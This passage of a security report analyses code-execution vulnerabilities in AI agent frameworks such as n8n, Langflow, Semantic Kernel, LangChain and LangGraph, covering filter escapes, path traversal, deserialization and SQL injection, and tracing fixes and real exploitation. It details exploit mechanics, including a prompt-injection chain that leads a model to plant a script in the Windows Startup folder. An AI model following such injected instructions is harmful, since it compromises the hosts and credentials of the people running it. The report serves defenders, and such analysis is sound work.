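A third advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), followed in July and concerns an option called `full_eval`. Python's `eval` accepts a dictionary of global names and another of local names, which together determine what an expression can refer to. Langroid passed an empty dictionary of local names to restrict the expression. But Python adds all its built-in functions to the global dictionary if that dictionary has no entry for them, so an expression could still import a module and run a system command directly.

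OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* (2026) notes that Langroid's code for searching stored documents made the same call with the same empty dictionary. Fixing only the table agent would have left the flaw in the search code. Version 0.65.2 is the first fixed release. The severity score of 10 assumes an attacker without an account. That fits a public chatbot whose developer has enabled `full_eval`, as in the demonstration, but overstates the danger for an agent that never uses the option.

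Correctly removing the built-in functions would have fixed this flaw, but the links between objects would have remained, as they did in Semantic Kernel.

### n8n's JavaScript expressions

The same problem occurs outside Python. It affected JavaScript in n8n, where users connect email, databases and language models by arranging blocks on a screen. Fields in those blocks can contain expressions, short pieces of JavaScript that n8n runs on its server, for example to convert an email address to lower case.

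The attacker here normally has an account and permission to edit workflows, so they don't need to manipulate a model. Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, also warns that an outsider could hide an expression in a shared workflow template and wait for somebody to import it. n8n stores credentials for connected services, encrypted with a key that the server process can read, so an attacker's code running in that process can decrypt them. Cohen adds that an attacker could redirect requests meant for a language model through another server and copy every prompt without disrupting the workflows.

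Rapid7 describes the first of these expression flaws, CVE-2025-68613, as insufficient isolation from the underlying runtime. It affected versions from 0.211.0 onward, and n8n fixed it in 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0.

#### Two escapes before Christmas

n8n's filter had five layers, and Cohen, whose company Pillar Security broke it, calls it "genuinely well-designed". It limited the global objects that an expression could use and parsed the expression into an AST. It then rewrote some functions to cut them off from the surrounding program, and blocked a list of dangerous property names. Finally, it turned the tree back into code and ran it.

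On December 21, 2025, Pillar's researchers reported an escape that combined three gaps:

- The filter checked property names in ordinary quotation marks but not in backticks, which JavaScript also accepts.
- One of the forbidden properties customises error reports. Through it, an expression could obtain a reference to the real global object, outside the restricted environment.
- The layer that rewrote functions ignored arrow functions, a shorter notation for writing them.

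n8n deployed a fix for the backticks two days later. On December 24, Pillar's researchers got past it by setting the same forbidden property with a standard JavaScript function that takes the property's name as an argument. The filter inspected property accesses and did not look inside the arguments of function calls. PraisonAI's direct mode had the same gap, in a different language and a different project.

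Pillar submitted a broader fix on December 25, and n8n released version 2.4.0 with a fix in January. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25049* (2026) describes the findings as additional exploits that followed the original flaw.

Cohen presents 2.4.0 as the comprehensive fix, but operators who stopped there were still exposed. On January 27, Nehorai (2026) disclosed another flaw in the expression filter, CVE-2026-1470, in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*. According to SecurityWeek, it relied on a deprecated JavaScript statement that the parser still supported. JFrog's *JFSA-2026-001651697* (2026) lists as vulnerable version 2.5.0 and every version from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.4.5. Corgea's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE* lists the fixed versions for Pillar's own findings as 1.123.17 and 2.5.2, not 2.4.0.

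Nehorai also found a way out of n8n's separate filter for Python code, CVE-2026-0863, despite hardening that n8n had added after earlier reports.

#### Changing the engine instead of the list

The expression filter kept failing through 2026. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, records further escapes on February 25 under CVE-2026-27577. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* describes a bypass in the code that handled computed property names. Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-72765, an escape through arrow function bodies that n8n fixed in versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1. Pillar's first exploit had already used a gap in the handling of arrow functions.

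Other attacks altered the filter itself. n8n inserted a call to a checking function around each property access in an expression. That function was a writable property of an object that expressions could reach. As SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* explains, an expression could replace the checking function by defining a field with the same name, after which forbidden names passed unchecked.

An expression could also tamper with the last step, in which n8n turned the inspected tree back into code. n8n used a standard JavaScript function to put text safely between quotation marks, and an expression could replace that function. Code that n8n generated later could then contain the attacker's instructions, even though they were not in the tree n8n had inspected. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026), published on September 8, lists 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 as the fixed versions.

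n8n has since stopped relying on the filter alone. From version 2.35.0, expressions on the server run by default in a V8 isolate, according to n8n's documentation. V8 is a JavaScript engine, and an isolate is a separate instance of it with its own memory. The engine enforces this boundary, not the operating system, but an expression can't cross it merely by using a property name that a list omits. n8n plans to deprecate the old engine, which runs expressions without isolation. Operators can still select it, and anyone who does still depends on the filter.

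### Shell commands

Agents often run shell commands as well as Python, particularly when they write software. A common precaution is to check each command against a list of forbidden programs or patterns. MS-Agent (CVE-2026-2256) and ag2 (CVE-2026-113663) both have flaws in how they pass model output to the shell. Adversa, a security company, tested 11 agents in its GuardFall survey and got past the filters of 10.

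That very poor result is unsurprising given how shells work. A shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and expands wildcards into the names of matching files. If one command contains another, the shell runs the inner one and inserts its output into the outer one. A filter that reads the command before these changes is checking text that can differ from what the shell finally runs. For example, quotation marks in the middle of a forbidden program's name can be enough to prevent a match, and the shell then removes them and starts the program.

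A filter could try to imitate the shell's rewriting, but the result often depends on things outside the command, such as the value of a variable or the files in a directory. Those can change between the check and the execution. Different shells also follow different rules, so a filter written for one can misread a command meant for another.

An allowlist of programs helps less than it seems to, because many ordinary utilities can start other programs. Some file-search tools, for example, can run a command on each file they find. Allowing the Python interpreter, which a coding agent almost always needs, permits any Python program. The filter's developer would have to check each approved program's options as well as its name, and recheck them as new versions add more.

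The framework can avoid most of the rewriting by not using a shell. It asks for a program name and a separate list of arguments, checks them, and has the operating system start the program directly. Quotation marks and variables in an argument are then just characters, as in a parameterised database query. The command the filter inspects is now the one that runs, although the approved program may still do something dangerous with its arguments. This approach also removes pipes, which feed one program's output into another, and other shell features that make these agents useful. If a developer restores the shell to get those features back, the inspected command can again differ from the one that runs.

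### Whether filters are still worth having

Filters do stop accidents. If a model misinterprets a request and generates a command that would delete the wrong directory, the command will usually be in its plainest form, which a short blocklist can catch. Nobody is trying to disguise the command, so most of the weaknesses described above don't matter. An operator loses little by adding such a check if it doesn't block too much ordinary work.

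Filters can also make an attack harder or less damaging. Pillar's researchers needed three separate gaps to escape from n8n the first time. In PraisonAI, Aizen got around the entire list of forbidden attributes but could not demonstrate code execution, partly because the filter still blocked imports. The flaw's lower severity score reflects this.

Filters don't slow attackers for long, though. Pillar's skilled researchers needed about a day to get past n8n's first patch. A less capable attacker might have taken much longer or given up, but once an exploit is public, others can copy it. Several of the PraisonAI and Langroid advisories include complete working examples, so the difficulty of finding the first escape protects only those who install the fix promptly.

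According to Cohen, sanitising input works well on ordinary websites because visitors have no reason to send code, so a filter can reject anything that resembles a program. Tools that expect code can't do this, so their filters have to distinguish good programs from bad ones, which is much harder. Cohen recommends isolating the execution environment instead of trying to anticipate every dangerous input.

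A filter does the most harm when people trust it enough to remove a stronger protection. PraisonAI's launch scripts skipped human approval for a tool whose default mode was called a sandbox, and anyone who trusted that name had little reason to object. An operator can keep a filter for the mistakes it catches, but should choose the agent's permissions and credentials as if there were no filter.

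## Files and saved objects that are later run as code

Filters like those in PraisonAI and n8n inspect text that an agent is about to run. Some attacks avoid them because the framework first saves the attacker's text, as a file or a stored message, without running it. A trusted program runs it later, such as Windows at the next sign-in or the framework itself when it rebuilds a saved conversation.

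Published descriptions of these flaws often don't distinguish between writing a file to the wrong folder, reading a secret, and running code. An attacker who can do one of these can't always do the others.

### Semantic Kernel's download helper

For developers who don't want to rely on a filter, Semantic Kernel has SessionsPythonPlugin, which sends the model's Python code to a sandbox in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The code runs there in a container with its own file system. Because the container enforces the isolation, a program can't escape by following links between Python objects. But CVE-2026-25592 let attackers escape without exploiting a flaw in the container.

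An agent that draws a chart in the sandbox has to get the chart out, so the plugin includes helper functions that copy files into and out of the sandbox. These helpers run on the host, the machine where the agent runs. In the .NET version of the library, a developer accidentally marked the download helper, `DownloadFileAsync`, with the attribute `[KernelFunction]`. That attribute adds a function to the list of tools the framework sends to the model, along with a description of its arguments. One argument, `localFilePath`, set where on the host to save the file, and the helper wrote to any path it received.

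Microsoft describes an attack in three steps:

1. An injected prompt leads the model to call `ExecuteCode`, the plugin's ordinary tool for running Python, which creates a script inside the sandbox. The script can't affect the host from there.
2. A second instruction leads the model to call `DownloadFileAsync` with the Windows Startup folder as the destination. The helper copies the script to the host.
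3. Windows runs the script the next time the user signs in.

The attacker's code reaches the host at the second step but doesn't run there until the third. The two tool calls, running some Python and then downloading the result, each look like normal work for a data-analysis agent. A person approving calls one at a time could easily have accepted both, unless they noticed the destination folder.

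The demonstration works only on Windows and only once somebody signs in. On a server that nobody signs in to, the script could sit unused for months, although an attacker could look for another folder whose contents some program runs. *CVE-2026-25592*, a page by the security vendor Enginsight, lists severity scores of 9.9 from NIST and 10 from GitHub, which assigned the CVE number. NIST scored the flaw as needing no user action, which overstates how easy the attack is if it uses the Startup folder.

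The delay also makes the attack harder to find afterwards. Both search queries Microsoft published for investigators look for suspicious programs started by the agent's process. Windows starts programs in the Startup folder, so neither query would find this script running. Microsoft separately recommends watching for agent processes that put scripts in Startup folders, which would catch the attack at the second step.

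#### Two separate repairs

Version 1.71.0 of the .NET library removed the attribute, so the framework no longer offers the download helper to the model. Microsoft says this change alone breaks the attack. The developers also added a check that resolves a path to its full location and compares it with a list of permitted directories.

Removing the attribute stops the model from calling the helper directly, but the helper can still write anywhere, and developers can still call it from their own code. If a developer writes a tool that saves a report by passing a model-generated file name to the helper, the model's output still determines the path, so this agent needs the path check.

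The path check controls where a file can go. If Microsoft had added only this check, a misled model could still have copied files from the sandbox into any permitted directory. It could have overwritten last month's report, for example, or planted code if a developer had permitted a directory from which another program loads plugins.

Developers who couldn't upgrade right away could build a rough version of the path check themselves. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* suggests a function that intercepts each call to the upload or download helper and allows only approved paths.

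The upload helper had the opposite flaw in both the Python and .NET libraries. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make it copy a private login key into the sandbox, where code written by the model could read it. This leaks secrets but doesn't run code on the host, though a stolen key may let the attacker log in to other machines. Microsoft describes the new upload protections as opt-in, so developers who upgrade should check that these protections are on.

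### Langflow's file names

An attacker could exploit Langflow's file flaws without involving a model, by sending the server a request that made it save a file where the attacker chose.

The first of these, CVE-2025-68478, was in the feature that saves a flow, Langflow's name for an agent someone has assembled on the screen. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68478* (2025), a request could include a path, and the server would create or overwrite a file there without restricting the directory. The attacker had less control over the file's contents, because the server always wrote the flow as JSON. OSV's *Langflow Vulnerable to External Control of File Name or Path* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1, based on serious tampering with files and no loss of secrets. It lists 1.7.0 as the fixed version, but a later advisory refers to a patch in 1.7.1.

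#### A check on one way in

GitHub's *Langflow has an Arbitrary File Write (RCE) via v2 API* (2026) explains how an attacker could get around the patch. Langflow relied on a check called `ValidatedFileName`, which inspected file names that arrived in a web address. The code that saved files, `LocalStorageService`, joined the user's folder and the file name into a path and wrote to it without checking that the path was still inside the folder.

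The upload feature took the file name from a header that the browser sends next to the file's contents, and Langflow passed that name directly to the storage code. A browser normally sends a harmless name such as `photo.png`, but an attacker's program can send any name, including one with the two-dot sequence that means "go up one folder". `ValidatedFileName` didn't apply to this header. The bypass received its own number, CVE-2026-33309.

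The upload flaw was more useful to an attacker than the original because the attacker also chose the file's contents. The person who reported it tested Langflow 1.7.3 by uploading a harmless text file, which landed outside the user's folder, beside the file that holds the server's secret key. According to the report, an attacker could use such a write to take control of the server by adding malicious Python components or overwriting the file that lists which keys may log in over SSH, the standard protocol for remote server access.

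The test demonstrated the write but not those later steps, which are plausible but depend on the installation. For example, replacing the list of login keys achieves nothing on a machine with no SSH server, and Langflow can overwrite only files that its account has permission to change.

The reporter recommended stripping any folders from the uploaded name and having the storage code check that the final path is inside the intended directory. The first change fixes this upload feature, while the second also protects any other feature, current or future, that saves files through the same code. NVD's *CVE-2026-33309 Detail* lists versions 1.2.0 to 1.8.1 as vulnerable, and GitHub lists 1.9.0 as the first fixed release.

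#### The same upload under another number

The security company Tenable reported a path traversal in the same upload feature and file-name field, and its report became CVE-2026-5027. Tenable also lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version, so this is very probably the same weakness under a second CVE number. VulnCheck's *Langflow < 1.9.0 Path Traversal via File Upload API* appears to describe the same weakness.

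The extra records caused confusion. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-5027 and described it as unpatched. GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-33309 had already listed the fixed version in March. An operator who followed only Tenable's number could have concluded that there was no fix to install.

The severity scores also differ. VulnCheck's advisory gives 7.2, The Hacker News reports 8.8 for CVE-2026-5027, and GitHub rates CVE-2026-33309 as critical. VulnCheck and GitHub scored different points in the same attack. VulnCheck counted damage to files and availability but no loss of secrets, while GitHub assumed that the attacker ends up with full control.

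All three advisories could also lead an operator to trust the login page too much. GitHub and VulnCheck describe the attacker as authenticated, but Langflow logs visitors in automatically by default. VulnCheck told SecurityWeek that an attacker could get a valid session with one request and then use the upload flaw. SecurityWeek also reports that about 7,000 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet, but doesn't say how many still ran a vulnerable version.

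Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice president of security research, announced on June 9 that attackers had successfully exploited the flaw on the company's decoy servers, according to The Stack (2026). The attackers had placed test files on the decoys. VulnCheck later counted more than 15,000 successful attempts against its decoys using this flaw and two others, but didn't give separate totals. The test files show that the write worked, but not that anyone went on to run code this way. Attackers who only wanted to find vulnerable servers would have had no reason to go further yet.

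#### Other components that save and read files

Other Langflow components also mishandled file paths. One of them can fetch data from a web address and save it. In versions up to 1.10.0, it took the file name from the remote server's reply, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8859* (2026). An attacker who controlled that server could therefore write outside the temporary directory without sending Langflow a request. INCIBE lists a severity score of 9.9. The component that saves a flow's output had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-9138, which IBM says anyone with a low-level account or a valid access key could exploit.

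CVE-2026-19306 let an attacker read files but not write them or run code. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19306* reports that, in Langflow versions up to 1.11.2, an attacker with an account could name any file on the server as a chat attachment. Langflow then copied the file's contents into the prompt and sent them to the model. An optional setting restricted other components' access to local files but did not apply to chat attachments. The flaw leaked secrets, including the keys Langflow uses to sign login sessions, and an attacker with such a key may be able to forge a session for a user with more privileges.

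### LangChain's object marker

Even when a framework saves an attacker's data in the right place, reading it back can be unsafe. A program keeps the objects it works with, such as chat messages and prompt templates, in memory. To store an object or send it elsewhere, the program writes it out as data, and deserialization later rebuilds it. The saved data has to name the kind of object, and rebuilding it usually means calling that kind's constructor, the function that sets up a new object. Someone who can alter the saved data may therefore be able to choose which functions the program calls.

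LangChain marks its own saved objects with a field named `lc`. When the loading functions `load()` and `loads()` find this field in a group of values, they rebuild the group as a LangChain object. Otherwise, they treat it as ordinary data.

LangChain marks its own saved objects with a field named `lc`, but ordinary data can contain a field with that name too. In CVE-2025-68664, the saving functions `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape such data, so LangChain later mistook it for one of its own objects.

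Developers had little reason to suspect this data because their own application had saved it. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists 12 affected uses, including an older way of streaming events, a feature for streaming logs and one for keeping message history. The most common route was through extra fields in the model's replies, such as `response_metadata`, which prompt injection can influence. A streaming feature then saved those fields and loaded them again in normal operation.

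#### Leaking secrets

The marker can stand for a secret as well as an object. By default, LangChain replaced such an entry with the value of the environment variable it named. An attacker who planted an entry could read that value if the rebuilt data later appeared somewhere visible to them, such as the chat history.

Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, found a way to steal secrets without seeing any replies. LangChain would rebuild only classes on an allowlist. Most of those had harmless constructors, but creating an instance of the class for connecting to Amazon's Bedrock model service sent a web request. The saved data could set the address for this request and put an environment variable into one of its headers. LangChain would then send the secret to the attacker's server while still rebuilding the object.

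#### Code execution only under further conditions

The researcher was looking for code execution and nearly found it. The allowlist included prompt templates, which can be written in the Jinja2 template language. Rendering a Jinja2 template, or filling in its gaps to produce the final text, can run Python code inside it. But loading a template doesn't render it, and Cyata found no way to make the loading functions do so. The attacker's code would run only if the application loaded the template and then rendered it.

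Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* states that the flaw lets remote attackers run arbitrary code. Cyata's findings don't go that far, and Cyata is the better source here because its researcher wanted code execution but reported finding no direct route to it. The official score of 9.3 also fits a leak better than code execution. It assumes a severe loss of secrets, limited tampering and no loss of availability, whereas an attacker who could run any code could normally do serious damage in all three respects.

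The fix, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the langchain-core package, escapes ordinary data that contains the marker. LangChain's developers also changed three defaults so that the loading functions accept a narrower list of classes, do not read environment variables, and block Jinja2 templates unless a developer allows them. These defaults should limit what an attacker can do if somebody finds another way to insert the marker. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

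Cyata thinks the flaw lasted two and a half years partly because it came from missing code. Reviewers checking for deserialization flaws tend to read the loading function, but the missing line belonged in the saving function.

### Prompt files that point to other files

LangChain also had an older way to store prompts, in configuration files. A configuration could include example questions and answers directly or give the path of another file that contained them. LangChain opened whatever path it found there. This flaw, CVE-2026-34070, only let attackers read files.

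*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes a hypothetical platform where users share prompt templates. An attacker uploads one that looks useful for customer support, but its examples field points to a file of login credentials on the server. When someone loads the template, LangChain reads the credentials into the prompt as if they were examples. The attacker still has to retrieve them, probably most simply by loading the template and asking the model to repeat its examples.

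LangChain's code limited this to text, JSON and YAML files. Tokarev, a researcher at the data security company Cyera, points out that organisations keep many credentials in those formats, including access tokens for cloud services. The attack doesn't run any code, and its severity score is 7.5.

The fix rejects absolute paths and paths that go up a folder, unless the developer passes `allow_dangerous_paths`. GitHub's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026) calls the affected functions undocumented leftovers and says LangChain will remove them in version 2.0.0. Tokarev describes them as public and documented. He reported the flaw on December 3, 2025, and LangChain released the patch in version 1.2.22 on March 26, 2026. The marker flaw was also reported on December 3, and LangChain fixed it within three weeks.

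### From a history search to code execution in LangGraph

LangGraph is LangChain's library for agents that work through many steps. At each step, it saves a checkpoint, which is a record of the agent's state. An application can search these checkpoints by calling `get_state_history()` with a filter made of keys and values. For example, it can filter on the key `user_id` and the value `alice` to show Alice her earlier conversations.

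When LangGraph stored checkpoints in SQLite, a small database that runs inside the application, it correctly passed the values in a search filter as query parameters but pasted the filter's keys into the text of the query. Anyone who could choose a key could therefore add SQL to the search (CVE-2025-67644).

On its own, the flaw leaks data. Tokarev gives the example of a company whose employees can look up their own conversations with an HR agent. An employee who supplies a malicious key can get everyone's conversations, including any passwords in them.

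In *From SQLi to RCE*, published by the security company Check Point in June, Yarden Porat (2026) shows that the same injection can lead to code execution when combined with CVE-2026-28277, a flaw in how LangGraph rebuilds checkpoints. Porat had also reported the `lc` flaw.

SQL can combine the results of a search with rows written into the query itself. Porat's injection used this to add a false checkpoint. LangGraph couldn't distinguish it from a row in the checkpoint table and began to rebuild it, so the attacker never had to store anything in the database.

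Each checkpoint row records the format of its own data, so the attacker could choose the format as well. Three were available. Python's pickle format can run code when a program loads it, but LangGraph turns it off by default, and JSON didn't lead to code execution. The third was MessagePack, or msgpack, a compact binary format that LangGraph's developers had extended to store Python objects. The extension read the names of a module and a function from the saved data, loaded the module, and called the function with an argument also taken from the data. An attacker could use this to call Python's function for running shell commands.

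LangGraph's flaw was worse than LangChain's in that its msgpack extension had no allowlist. In LangChain, data with a forged `lc` marker could create only objects on an allowlist, so Cyata had to search the list for a class with a side effect an attacker could use. In Porat's attack on LangGraph, the SQL injection supplies the false checkpoint and can leak stored conversations, but the attacker's code runs only when LangGraph rebuilds the msgpack data.

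The attack works only on applications that expose the history search and let users control the filter's keys, which is less common than letting them supply a value such as a date. Check Point notes that LangChain's hosted service uses a different database, PostgreSQL, and isn't vulnerable. LangGraph's storage package for the Redis database had the same flaw in how it handled keys (CVE-2026-27022). Check Point says Redis users are also exposed to the full attack, although Porat demonstrates each step only for SQLite.

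The Hacker News (2026) lists CVSS scores of 7.3 for the SQL injection and 6.8 for the msgpack flaw. Neither is critical, so an operator who patches only critical flaws would have left both in place. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so neither score reflects what an attacker could do by combining them.

LangChain's developers had fixed all the flaws by the time Porat published. They fixed the SQLite search in langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1, released in December 2025, and the Redis search in langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2, released in February 2026. Porat also reported places where LangGraph inserted values declared as whole numbers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into queries. Python doesn't enforce declared types, so these values could have been text containing SQL. The developers changed the queries to pass them as parameters.

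The msgpack fix came last, on March 5, in version 4.0.1 of langgraph-checkpoint. The December patch had already blocked Porat's route through SQLite by preventing the false row. But between the two patches, LangGraph still called whatever function a msgpack checkpoint named, so anyone who found another way to write to the checkpoint database could have run code on the server.

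## Servers that run code without checking who asks

The attack on LangGraph worked only if an application let its users choose the keys of a search filter. Langflow, by contrast, lets users rewrite the Python code behind each block in its visual editor, and the server runs whatever they write. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature" and notes that Langflow by design does not sandbox the code.

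An attacker can therefore run code on a Langflow server just by getting it to treat them as a user, without having to mislead a model, break out of a string or defeat a filter. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to pass as a user, and attackers have used many of them.

Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, calls four Langflow CVEs from 2024 questionable because they seem to apply only if the attacker already has a login or the operator has turned logins off. In either case, Langflow would have run the attacker's code anyway. Horizon3.ai's researchers wanted to know what someone without a login could do when logins were on. They say most internet-facing Langflow servers run this way.

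### The code checker

Langflow's `/api/v1/validate/code` endpoint checked a component's Python for mistakes. It did not require a login, and it passed part of the submitted code to `exec` (CVE-2025-3248).

The endpoint parsed the code into an AST, tried the import statements, and passed only the function definitions to `exec`. This probably looked safe because defining a function doesn't run the instructions inside it. But Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately, including decorators (expressions above the function that modify it) and the default values of arguments. Sunkavally put code in a decorator, and another researcher later put code in a default value, so it ran even though the functions themselves never did.

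The attacker could also see the code's results by making it raise an error, because the server included the error's text in its reply. Sunkavally used this to read the server's environment variables, which contained the superuser's name and password.

Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on February 22, 2025. Langflow's developers merged a fix on March 5 but didn't release it until March 31, in version 1.3.0. For nearly four weeks, anyone following the project's public code could see the flaw, but users had no new version to install. A public exploit appeared on April 9, two days after the CVE record. At that point, more than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet.

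The fix put the endpoint behind a login. Sunkavally points out that an ordinary user could still use it to gain superuser rights, but such a user could already do that by editing a component. The patch restored the rule that only logged-in users could run code. The protection this gave depended on whether every other endpoint that led to `exec` also required a login, and on how hard it was to get one.

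### Public flows

One endpoint had to accept unauthenticated requests, because a Langflow user can mark a flow as public and share a link that lets visitors chat with it without an account. The researcher who found CVE-2026-33017 wrote in HackerNoon that most Langflow chatbots in production work this way.

The researcher compared the code for this public endpoint with the code for building a flow while logged in. Both accepted an optional parameter called `data`. If a request included it, the server built the flow described there instead of loading the saved one from its database. This lets someone try a change in the editor before saving it. On the public endpoint, it let a visitor replace the chatbot with their own flow, including the Python behind each block.

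An attack took one request:

1. The attacker sent a flow definition to the public endpoint, along with the identifier of any public flow on that server. A shared chatbot link was enough to find one.
2. The server went through the blocks in the definition and extracted the code for each.
3. To prepare the blocks, it passed parts of that code to `exec`, the same call that the code checker had used. These parts included assignments, which can call any function to get the value they store.
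4. The attacker's code ran while the server was still building the flow, so the flow itself didn't have to work.

The researcher tried this six times on version 1.7.3, and it worked every time.

Langflow's developers couldn't fix this flaw by requiring a login, as they had with the code checker, because that would have locked every visitor out of every public chatbot. The researcher instead recommended removing `data` from the public endpoint, so that visitors could still type their own input but could run only the flow its owner had saved.

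Sources differ slightly on which versions are safe. The researcher lists versions up to 1.8.1 as affected. OSV's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version but also links to release 1.8.2 as a fix. Version 1.9.0 is therefore the safer minimum.

#### Twenty hours

The researcher reported the flaw on February 25, 2026, and sent reminders before the developers replied on March 10. They merged a fix the same day, then closed the advisory without publishing it. The researcher objected that without a CVE number, automatic alerts would not reach the people running Langflow. The developers, who said they were new to this process, reopened the advisory and published it on March 16, and the flaw received a CVE number the next day.

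Attackers were much faster. The security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt on its decoy servers within 20 hours of disclosure, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026). Just under 25 hours after disclosure, an attacker took sensitive data from a decoy. An operator who read the advisory one afternoon and upgraded the next evening could have been too late.

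SC Media dates the disclosure to March 17, a week after the fix appeared in Langflow's public code. Sysdig's figure measures how soon after the announcement attackers reached its decoys, but someone watching the code could have attacked other servers earlier. According to GCVE (2026), CISA added the flaw to its catalog on March 25, a week after the first recorded attack.

In August, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed a similar flaw in a newer public endpoint that lets agents on different systems exchange messages. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that a stranger could run code through the endpoint if the operator had turned the feature on and published an agent that required no login (CVE-2026-19286).

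### Getting a login

Langflow lets logged-in users run code by design, so an attacker with a login could do so even if every endpoint that runs code required authentication. Several flaws that affected only the login therefore allowed remote code execution.

CVE-2025-34291, which Obsidian Security described in December 2025, let a web page obtain a user's access token. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading another site's replies. A server can relax this rule for sites it trusts, but Langflow relaxed it too far. Langflow also identified users with a cookie, a small piece of data that a browser stores and sends back with later requests, and allowed browsers to send it even with requests from other sites' pages.

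Thrunt's *Langflow Origin Validation Error Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces CISA's description of how these two settings combined. The victim only had to open a hostile page in a browser logged in to Langflow. The page sent Langflow a request to renew the victim's login, the browser attached the cookie, and the page read the new login token from the reply. With that token, the attacker could call the endpoints that run code.

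A firewall offers limited protection against this because the request comes from the victim's own browser, which may be on the same internal network as the server. The Hacker News (2026) lists a severity score of 9.4 for the flaw.

#### Automatic login

On many servers, an attacker did not need to steal a login because the `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` setting made every visitor a superuser. This automatic login also made the upload flaw easier to exploit. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes a warning in Langflow's code that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". It was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released in October 2026.

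This default undid the 2025 repair of the code checker. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9198* (2026), an attacker could request a superuser token from the server's `auto_login` endpoint and use it at `/api/v1/validate/code`. The token satisfied the login check that Langflow had added there. INCIBE lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. Users who had upgraded in 2025 to escape the original flaw but kept the default settings had gained very little protection.

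If most internet-facing servers have logins turned on, as Horizon3.ai's researchers wrote in 2025, CVE-2026-9198 threatens only a minority of them. These would mostly be servers that somebody set up for an experiment and put online without changing the defaults. Such servers are also the least likely to be upgraded promptly.

INCIBE's entry implies that version 1.10.1 fixed the problem, but IBM published four more Langflow flaws on October 28 and described one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Two of the four score 9.8 and require no account. One lets attackers bypass authentication (CVE-2026-93680), and the other lets them run arbitrary code (CVE-2026-110186). Both affect versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offers no workaround.

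Version 1.13.0 fixes all four and turns automatic login off by default. The Hacker News warns operators who relied on automatic login to prepare their existing account for a password before upgrading. Reinstalling Langflow to get back in after being locked out can permanently delete their flows.

#### Forged tokens

An attacker who has the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens can forge a token instead of asking for one.

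Before version 1.7.1, Langflow's endpoint for downloading profile pictures let anyone read any file the server could open, including the one that holds the key. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports requests matching this attack from 275 network addresses between August 19 and August 31. On its own, the flaw only leaks files, and CrowdSec describes the exploitation as limited.

CrowdSec tells operators to upgrade and then replace the key. The second step is easy to forget, but without it the upgrade may achieve little, because an attacker who has already copied the key can still sign tokens.

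### What attackers did with Langflow

The first attackers to exploit Langflow widely seem to have treated it like any other poorly protected server. In June 2025, the security company Trend Micro reported that they were using the code checker flaw to install Flodrix, malware that adds a machine to a botnet, or group of hijacked computers. Its operators can use the botnet to flood other sites with traffic, a task for which an agent's tools and prompts are of no use.

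A Langflow server usually holds credentials, though, which are more valuable than its bandwidth. The researcher who found the public-flow flaw says the server's environment can contain database passwords, credentials for cloud services, and keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers. Someone who steals a model provider's key can use the model at the key owner's expense.

The Hacker News reports that CISA had added six Langflow flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog by October 30, 2026. Five of them can lead to an attacker's code running on the server. The sixth let a logged-in user run another user's flow, which NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) attributes to a missing ownership check. The attacker's gain depended on what that flow could do. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) and *CVE-2026-0770* (2026) reproduce CISA's data for two of the other five flaws.

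| Flaw | Weakness | Added to KEV | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The code checker ran code for strangers | May 5, 2025 | Intruder |
| CVE-2026-33017 | The public endpoint built a stranger's flow | March 25, 2026 | GCVE |
| CVE-2025-34291 | A web page could obtain a user's login token | May 21, 2026 | Thrunt |
| CVE-2026-55255 | A user could run another user's flow | July 7, 2026 | NVD |
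| CVE-2026-0770 | Langflow loaded functions from an untrusted source | July 21, 2026 | *CVE-2026-0770* |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login opened the code checker | August 4, 2026 | NVD |

CISA gave federal agencies 21 days to deal with the first of these flaws and 14 days for each of the next two. It allowed three days for CVE-2026-55255 and CVE-2026-9198, which it listed after its June directive on deadlines.

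Attackers have tried more than six Langflow flaws. The catalog didn't include the upload flaw that VulnCheck's decoys recorded in June, the profile-picture flaw that CrowdSec tracked in August, or CVE-2026-0768, which lets an attacker run Python without logging in. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 on September 1.

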